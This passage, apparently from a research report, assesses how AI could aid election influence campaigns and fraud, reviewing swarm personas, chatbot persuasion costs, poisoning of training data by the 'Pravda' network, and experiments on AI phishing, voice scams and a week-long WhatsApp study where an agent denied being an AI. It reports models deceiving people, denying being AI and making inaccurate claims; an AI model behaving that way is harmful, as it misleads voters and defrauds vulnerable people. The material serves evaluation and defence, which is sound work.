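A more ambitious campaign would use AI to run the accounts as well as to write for them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, argue that this could overcome the limits of earlier operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
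- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's reactions in real time,
- need little human supervision, and
- work across several platforms.

Each property could affect a different part of the formula. An account that spends months discussing football or childcare can gain real followers before it mentions politics, which raises r. Varied writing and irregular posting times make it harder for platforms to detect coordination, so the accounts survive longer. Constantly testing different versions of a message could raise s, and continued contact could raise d by renewing the message before it fades.

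The paper puts most weight on false consensus. People take cues from what those around them seem to believe, and a crowd's judgement is worth more than one person's only if its members judge independently. If one operator controls a hundred apparently unconnected members of a community, the other members may count one opinion a hundred times. This answers the point about the BBC, because a swarm does not need a famous institution's reputation if its targets trust their neighbours and cannot tell that the neighbours are invented.

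This argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the routes to harm as conditional, and say that platform design and growing public scepticism could weaken them. They agree that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, while noting that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. The sceptics would attribute it to voters' resistance, in which case faster operators would not make such a campaign succeed. A field test of accounts that build up trust over months could help decide between these explanations, but it would be hard to run ethically.

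A weakness of testing messages at machine speed is that a swarm would mostly see likes, replies and shares, whereas Working America improved its results by surveying voters and measuring changes in their preferences. Budak and colleagues warn that public engagement differs systematically from what people read in private, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that messages people rate as persuasive are often no better at changing minds. A swarm that optimised for reactions might become very good at entertaining people who already agree with its messages. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to infer voting intentions from users' responses, which would be a better guide if the inferences were accurate.

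The operations that OpenAI has exposed contain parts of this design. An internal work report from one of the Chinese operations described in June 2026 recommended trustworthy everyday personas, lifestyle content, interactions between accounts and repeated testing of topics and audiences. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. But people were doing the planning, so the lack of spread is weak evidence about a network that could run itself.

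Opponents could also use AI personas to reply. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would cancel out, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest groups will not impersonate people. If they are right, u stays small even when both sides have the same models.

Some damage would not show up as changed votes. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or a candidate until that person withdraws from public life. An operation can even benefit from exposure, if people conclude that nobody online is real. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) adds forged election records and messages that discourage people from voting. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Someone who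 stays home because of such a call has not changed their opinion of any candidate. The margin moves by one vote, instead of the two it would move if they switched candidates, but the caller doesn't have to overcome party loyalty. An assessor should model this separately from vote switching, with the number of people who don't vote as the outcome.

Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI altered election results in 2024. This counts against predictions that deepfakes would cause a landslide, but it is less informative about small effects, since a gain of 2,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million would be almost impossible to see in the results. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned against a false sense of security during that year's elections. Models have improved greatly since then, but this alone does not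 give an operator more followers.

### Conversations with a chatbot

The third route is to have the model talk to voters one at a time. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost in the United States. In their experiments, a chatbot persuaded the people exposed to it about as well as a campaign video did. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The cost of a persuaded voter is the cost of one contact divided by the lasting shift. They recruited people in three ways and compared the results with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

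| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting shift assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If that fell to zero, the cost per persuaded voter on the first chatbot route would drop by only a dollar, because nearly all the money went to finding people willing to talk.

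The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would lose almost all of its effect outside the experiment and the chatbot would lose none. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which cut the advertisement's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. With the median answer, the lasting effect is 0.7 points and the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would then cost seven to ten times as much per persuaded voter, even if it kept its full effect. It would probably lose some, because the Prolific participants engaged with it more than the people recruited through Meta did.

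Persuading a voter about tuition fees also doesn't necessarily change who they vote for. Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact in a general election persuades about one voter in 800. If a chatbot did no better, at $2.64 per conversation, each vote gained would cost about $2,100. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, so current models could be more persuasive. Without cheaper recruitment, the lasting shift would have to double to halve the cost per vote.

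Reaching enough people is another obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement with the reward, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to all 10 million voters in the worked example would produce about 88,000 conversations and 4,400 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as more people used chatbots.

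All these costs apply to a campaign that has to persuade strangers to open a conversation. The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to, because its users arrive on their own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. An operator that wanted to favour a party could change the model's instructions and influence every political conversation at once, at almost no extra cost per person. A government with power over the company, or an employee acting in secret, could potentially do the same.

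In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. If 7% of the 10 million voters in the example asked a biased chatbot about the election, it would reach 700,000 people. If it produced the same 3-point shift and a third of that shift lasted, the operator would gain 7,000 votes. The size of the shift is still invented, and a subtle bias might have a much smaller effect than an open attempt to persuade. But users may come back many times before an election, and no opponent takes part in the conversation. In the same survey, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political information, which limits the effect for now.

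Outsiders may be trying to bias chatbots as well. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda", which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant mainly to be collected by software that gathers training data for AI models. If false claims from these articles end up in a model, the network can reach the model's users without attracting readers to its own sites.

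The operator route needs its own threat model because the attacker controls the system. Developers usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests from users. A model could pass every such test and still follow its owner's instructions to give slanted answers to people who ask ordinary questions about an election.

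## Testing whether a model can deceive one person

To test whether a model makes fraud easier, researchers need to know how people respond to it. They cannot defraud people to find out, so they use substitutes. The cheapest is a second AI model that plays the victim. Other studies ask volunteers how they would react to a recorded call, send people harmless phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up information), or have participants chat for days with a partner they believe is human. This last test most resembles a real romance fraud, but it is also the smallest and the hardest to justify ethically.

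### Simulated victims

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a safety report on a model from early 2025, describes a test called MakeMePay. One model plays a con artist, and the other plays someone who has just received $100 and is supposed to spend it rationally. In 1,000 conversations, GPT-4.5 got a payment from GPT-4o 57% of the time, more often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI's deep research system succeeded less often but took more money, 21% of everything available. GPT-4.5 took less because it used a strategy of asking for as little as $2 or $3, which also helped it succeed more often.

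The 57% measures how readily GPT-4o gives away imaginary money, and there is no known way to convert it into a rate for people. OpenAI was reconsidering its approach at the time because real persuasion also depends on how a message is personalised, how widely it spreads and how people encounter it over time.

Later simulations cover more of the fraud. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) follows AI agents on a simulated social platform from the public lure through private trust-building to the transfer of money. Success generally rose with a model's overall ability, and more capable models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 reached success rates of 60% to 64% in individual conversations. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious model, refused only 0.3% of the time. Developers can repeat such a test on every new model at little cost, which makes it a reasonable early warning. But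 a higher score may only mean that the new model is better at deceiving other AI models.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), another study in which models play both parts, notes that its simulated victims lack people's emotions, background knowledge and ability to act outside the chat (a real victim might call a bank or a relative). The study also used a single "ordinary user" as the victim, although age, financial literacy and familiarity with technology all affect who falls for a scam. This is a serious weakness in a fraud test, because fraudsters make their money from unusually susceptible people. Developers also discount such results. When a version of its Mythos 5.1 model scored in a worrying range on a 2026 test of influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

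Simulation is better suited to testing whether a model will agree to help, because the assessor is measuring the model's behaviour and an unrealistic victim matters less. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it runs simulated romance scams before every model launch and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them. The academics whose work he covered replied that this figure probably reflects whole scams, including the pitch for a fake investment. In scam compounds, a model would handle only the friendly conversation before a senior operator takes over. A refusal test for romance-baiting should therefore include conversations that stop before anyone mentions money.

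### Recorded and live calls

Phone fraud used to need one human caller per victim. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI voices could replace the callers. They gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call made by a human or with one of six AI voice systems, and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The rate reached 36% for a call in a cloned voice that claimed to be from a sister in distress.

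These are answers to a survey question about a stranger's phone call. Counting "unsure" as compliance raises the rate, but people in a real panic may do things they would deny in a survey, so the rate could be too high or too low. The participants could not talk back to the caller. A survey of this size could hardly use a voice that each listener knew, so the result for the sister leaves out the main advantage of cloning, which is that the victim recognises the voice. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about executive impersonation.

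The participants were on their guard. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, reports that participants correctly identified human callers as human less than half the time. People who used AI often were no better at spotting AI voices than people who never did. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the caller was a machine. An assessor who measured only how human a voice sounds would miss that predictor.

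In the same work, Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. But building the calling system would first cost roughly $16,120 in labour, and the calls would have to run around the clock for 226 to 655 days to earn that back. They conclude that the present danger comes from cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. That seems right for an attacker who would otherwise pay American wages, but less so for compounds with captive workers.

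*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a test that is closer to real phone fraud ("vishing" is voice phishing). An AI system called volunteers who did not know that the caller was a machine or what it was after. Asking for their real secrets would have been unethical, so the researchers gave each volunteer information to use in the call, some of it marked as sensitive. Afterwards the volunteers rated how trustworthy the caller was, then learned that it was an AI and rated how realistic it had seemed. Volunteers lose nothing by disclosing the information they were given, so they may be less careful with it than with their own bank details, but the test still measures what people do rather than what they say they would do. The researchers also gave each new group a stronger warning about unfamiliar callers, so an assessor can use this design to measure how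 much a warning helps.

### Phishing emails

An email experiment can measure real behaviour at low cost, because people receive the message in their own inbox and either click the link or don't. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Spear phishing means tailoring the message to the recipient. For one group, an AI system looked up each person online and wrote the email itself, and 54% of recipients clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for emails by AI with human help, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

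This is strong evidence that the tailored emails beat the ordinary ones, but much weaker evidence that AI equals human experts. With about 25 people per group, two results of 54% are compatible with a true difference of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a large effect, which is much easier than establishing equality.

The absolute rates are also likely to be higher than in a real attack. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same study, reports that the researchers recruited people around universities with a $5 gift card or donation and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", which gave them a reason to open the messages. The volunteers also gave their affiliation and field of work, which a criminal's targets would not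 do, and this made it easy for the AI to find the right person online.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the first large-scale test of personalised AI phishing in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They generated the personalised AI emails with small open models that an attacker could run privately, after training the models further on examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the generic AI email.

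| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails because it divides by the number sent in that row and by the number delivered in the others.)

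Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate. The true effect is probably smaller, because they could personalise emails only for employees who had information about themselves online, whereas most of the people who got generic emails had none. Among the about 600 employees who had online information but received a generic email, the click rate was roughly 7% for AI-written emails and 5% for the human-written one. Compared with this group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2.

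On the other hand, the employees had been warned that phishing tests were coming, and better models than the small open ones already existed. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, although a separate check suggested this made little difference, since the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on older people, whom fraudsters often target. They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three emails. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the 268 emails. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank stopped the payment. The study did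 not test human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people but not that AI makes them easier to deceive. Members of a computer club may also be more careful than other people their age.

### A week of conversation

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment to test whether a model can keep up a false friendship, which email tests cannot show. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat with two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI.

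Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic and limited them to text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a backup. Software kept track of earlier conversations and made the replies seem more human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform used in a real fraud.

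Twenty-two people completed the experiment. According to Greenberg, they gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 on a five-point scale and the human 3.31. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if participants trusted both partners equally (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but was too small to rule out chance in reliability and trust in online communication. 46% agreed to install the app when the AI asked, and 18% when the human did.

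The difference in installations is less certain than it looks. The percentages correspond to 10 of 22 people for the AI and 4 of 22 for the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it. Since every participant received both requests, the right comparison counts only those who installed one app but not the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and none installed only the human's, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. With any less overlap, the difference is no longer significant at the usual 5% level, and with no overlap p is 0.18.

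The partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve, having mentioned this work two days earlier. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to try a game, whoever is asking. The researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have looked suspicious. They could have swapped the apps between the partners for half of the participants to separate the effect of the partner from that of the request.

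Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that these staff lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of people doing forced labour. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which was easily available and always attentive. That advantage may be smaller against a scam worker who faces violence for missing a quota than against a university employee with other things to do.

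Some features of the experiment probably raised trust in both partners. According to the participants' instructions, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing the app meant trusting a university's researchers rather than a complete stranger. The participants had also agreed to talk every day, while real targets can stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end. The researchers say they lacked time or interest, but most scam targets also escape by losing interest.

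Participants risked no money, and they could install the app in a minute and delete it afterwards, so the 46% installation rate doesn't show how many people would have invested their savings. The conversations also lasted only a week, much less than many real romance scams, though a scammer's conversation only has to last until a senior operator takes over.

The experiment better supports a more modest claim, that an AI agent from early 2025 could talk to people for a week without most of them realising what it was, and that they liked it at least as much as a briefly trained human. Only one participant worked out without being told that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the result also suggests that the signs were visible to people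 who had a reason to look for them. If so, a simple warning, which the experiment did not test, might protect people better than the trust scores imply.

The models in the week-long experiment are now old. In 2025 the researchers asked three companies' models, each playing a character, whether they were AI, and every model denied it every time. The researchers repeated the questions in 2026, and Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the user objected that such deception was unethical. When the user simply asked whether it was a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations, and Claude never did. These tests measured only whether models admit to being AI. Finding out whether current models also build more trust would take another week-long experiment.

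### What to count, and against whom

An assessor should choose the measure of success based on the threat model. Clicks are a sensible measure if the attacker wants to install malicious software, and disclosed secrets are if the attacker wants a password. Neither measure is much evidence of whether a romance-baiting victim would pay. To observe payments without harming anyone, an assessor could give participants money that they are free to keep and see whether they hand it over, so that any loss is real but small. But people may be less careful with money they have just been given than with their pension.

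Whether AI does better or worse than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. AI equalled the human experts in the study by Heiding and colleagues, lost badly to a human in the German one, and won in the week-long conversation. The human in the German study was a senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target's email, while the human in the WhatsApp experiment was a trained amateur. For a threat model about scam compounds, the best comparison would be an experienced worker who already uses ChatGPT. Comparing a new model with an unaided amateur would overstate how much it adds, because the compounds already have some of that help.

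Tests also need to measure the time and money spent per success. In the German study, a human-written email was more than twice as likely to get a click as an AI-written one, but each took an expert seven minutes, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost around 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. Comparing success rates alone would have shown no uplift from AI in that experiment, although an attacker with thousands of targets would have gained a great deal from using it.

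### Whether to deceive participants

People behave differently when they know they are in a fraud experiment, so most of these studies hid something from their participants. The email volunteers knew they would receive emails but not that the emails were phishing. The WhatsApp participants did not know that one of their partners was a machine. The German employees gave no consent, because the training was compulsory. The university's staff council approved this, and Czybik and colleagues argue that the employees would have received test emails anyway. That argument justifies sending a single email, which takes a moment to read and leads to a page of advice, but it would not justify pretending to be someone's friend for a week.

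An ethics board allowed the deception in the WhatsApp experiment because it judged that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that telling people in advance would have defeated the purpose, and that no honest alternative would work. The researchers screened out people in severe distress, set up automatic alerts for signs of anxiety or self-harm, and had staff check the chats twice a day. Participants learned the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted. The researchers reported that no one was harmed, but the deception mattered to at least one participant, who wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

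Scam compounds look for lonely people, who are also the most likely to suffer if a friend turns out to be invented. Screening them out of a study protects them but makes the model look safer than it is, while including them in a long covert experiment would mean deceiving them in some of the ways a fraudster does.

Assessors can learn something about vulnerable groups without going that far. Heiding and Lermen recruited through organisations that older people already belonged to, limited the deception to a few emails, and immediately showed an explanation to anyone who clicked. Several participants said they were glad to have learned from it. For people who are isolated or have already lost money to fraud, an assessor could use an openly announced exercise with invented personal details, like those in the 2024 phone experiment. This would probably underestimate how easily they can be deceived,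 but it would show whether they are easier to deceive than other people under the same conditions. The assessor could then use that difference to adjust results from less vulnerable volunteers.

### When success is rare

All the experiments above report success rates of several percent or more, but fraud can be profitable at far lower rates. If each target costs $20 and each victim pays $50,000, as in the earlier illustration, the fraudster breaks even when one target in 2,500 (0.04%) pays. At such rates, a small experiment can easily record no successes.

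Suppose that an assessor tests a model on n people and none of them falls for it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a model that deceives none of 100 people could still have a true success rate of about 3%, which would mean 3,000 victims if a fraudster approached 100,000 similar people. An assessor would need to test 600 people without a success to rule out a rate of 0.5%, and about 7,500 to rule out 0.04%.

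In the study of older Americans, nobody clicked on any of the 40 emails written by DeepSeek's model or the 33 written by OpenAI's. Meta's model got 8 clicks from 91 emails, or about 9%. Zero clicks from 33 emails are also compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, so these results don't show that the other two models are worse at phishing than Meta's. The real uncertainty is even greater, because some people received several emails and the emails used different stories.

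Comparing two groups takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 46% | 40 |
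| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A rise from 0.5% to 1% would double the number of victims. Detecting that rise in a week-long trial with 15 minutes of chat a day would require 4,700 people talking to the AI and another 4,700 talking to humans. The human partners alone would spend more than 8,000 hours chatting, so no one is likely to run that experiment before each model release.

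Success rates and average trust scores can hide the few people who are deceived most badly. In an invented example, one model persuades 10% of people to send $20, and another persuades 0.5% to send $50,000. The first succeeds 20 times as often, but it takes an average of $2 per person approached, while the second takes $250. In a test on 100 people, the second, more dangerous model would have about a 61% chance of persuading no one. A half-point rise in average trust could mean that everyone became slightly more trusting, or that a few people came to trust the model completely, and a fraudster cares mainly about those few. Assessors should report the whole distribution of results, including the amounts lost, and give an upper limit on the success rate when they find no successes.

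A study needs fewer people if it measures an earlier and more common step, such as agreeing to install an app. If 5% of people take that step without the model and 10% with it, 430 people per group are enough. But twice as many installations mean twice as many victims only if the additional people are as likely to pay as the others, and they may well be more hesitant. A study can also use fewer people by testing those who are more likely than average to be deceived, which matches how fraudsters choose their targets. However, this brings back the ethical problem, because the groups that would allow the smallest samples are the ones that an ethics board has most reason to protect.

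## Testing whether a model can shift beliefs across a population

Researchers testing for mass persuasion try to detect a small average change in belief among many people, rather than the rare, large losses they look for in fraud tests. They can measure this change with an online survey in which participants discuss a policy with a chatbot. Nobody loses money, and the researchers can explain the purpose afterwards. These experiments are often much larger and more precise than fraud studies, but it is hard to work out what their results mean for an election.

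Most of them follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to talk with a model that argues for the statement, or to a control group that hears no argument.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for where each person started.
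5. Weeks or months later, they ask the same people again.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and afterwards the model's group averages 50 and the control group 42. The model's group rose by 10 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 8 points. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question, and random assignment makes such changes equal on average in both groups. Random assignment doesn't remove the temptation to please the researchers, which is stronger for someone who has just heard an argument.

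An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. An assessor who cares about votes should also count how many people crossed the midpoint or named a different candidate.

### How many people to test

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

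n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the shift in points and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 2-point shift takes 2 × 7.85 × 625 / 4, or about 2,500 people per group. Two points is a realistic target. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that written messages from AI moved support for policies by roughly 2 to 4 points.

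Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If the correlation between first and second answers is ρ, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The last column assumes ρ = 0.8.

| Shift to detect | People per group | People per group, adjusting for first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 35 |
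| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 14,100 |

The same formula applies to a comparison between two models. With 100 people per group, researchers can show that a model shifts opinions by 10 points, but they need almost 10,000 per group to show that its successor shifts them by 11. Follow-ups also need large samples. If a 2-point shift fades to a third of its size, researchers need about 22,000 people per group to detect what remains without the adjustment, and they must recruit more because some participants won't come back.

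### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant. On average, a conversation shifted participants' agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group.

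| What changed | Comparison | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Provide facts and evidence" against simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | With and without a reward model | 2.3 points |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | With and without a reward model | 0.6 points |
| The developer's own training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
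| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The reward model was a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test of an open model as released will therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined propagandist could make the model.

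Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models that their developers had trained for conversation, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5. General ability may be a better predictor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were also more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes strengthened people's original opinions. The two GPT-4o results came from the same product at different dates, so an assessor has to repeat the test when a developer retrains a model, even if its name stays the same.

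The finding that personalisation has a small effect is more disputed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) says there is a consensus that personalisation is important, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81%. That experiment compared GPT-4 using personal data with human debaters who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared AI messages with each other and found that customised ones were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are much larger and isolate personalisation, so they deserve more weight, at least for arguments about policy. They don't test whether personal details help a fraudster win someone's affection.

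Statements that sounded factual mattered most for persuasion. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The model was less persuasive when told to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to draw out the participant's opinions before arguing, than when told only to be persuasive.

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. A search-enabled model, which Hackenburg and colleagues validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. It rated 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the instructions emphasised facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points and produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced fewer than six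 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product of how many claims the models made. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. An assessor should report accuracy separately from the size of the shift in opinion, because a campaign can move opinion with true claims and a high rate of false ones does not explain a model's success.

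Models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. This instruction would restrain a campaign less if accurate facts supported its case.

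### Votes and other acts

Opinions about policy are easier to change than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot persuasion on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Science in Poland reports that, on a 0 to 100 scale of candidate preference, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. Those shifts are about four times the effect of advertisements measured in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine.

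Changes in stated votes were smaller. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, Americans were 2.1 percentage points more likely than before to say they would vote for her. The equivalent increase for Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot was 1.4 points. Some of these changes may have happened anyway, since there was no untreated group to compare them with. Lin and colleagues also compared people who talked to the Harris chatbot with people who talked to the Trump one, and found a difference of 3.1 points in support for Harris. This comparison is sounder, but it measures the two chatbots' combined effect, adding the support one gained for Harris to the support the other took away from her.

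If only the 2.1-point change is real and a third of it lasts, a campaign that reached 200,000 similar people would gain about 1,400 votes. This estimate is a little lower than the one in the worked example for mass persuasion, and it does not account for opponents or for how the participants were recruited.

Talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate also made supporters rate themselves as more likely to vote, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 points for Harris supporters. More than half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left little room for an increase.

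Differences between the contests may explain some of the variation. According to Scientific American, the largest shift came in a smaller experiment, with 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Voters had no party label to follow, and traditional campaigns also do better under those conditions. In Canada, facts again seemed to help. The chatbot for Pierre Poilievre raised his stated vote by 7.2 points normally and by 2.5 points when instructed to avoid facts and evidence, though the equivalent difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, was not significant.

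A stated vote is only a survey answer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address, or to donate to the organisation behind one. Across two studies with 14,779 people, conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had sizeable effects on what people did. But effects on attitudes and actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information worked less well for actions. The model that is best at changing opinions may therefore not be the best at getting people to act, so assessors should measure actions directly if their threat model depends on them.

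### How long the effect lasts

The result that would most encourage someone hoping to persuade people with AI comes from a study that aimed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. The researchers detected no loss of the effect ten days or two months later.

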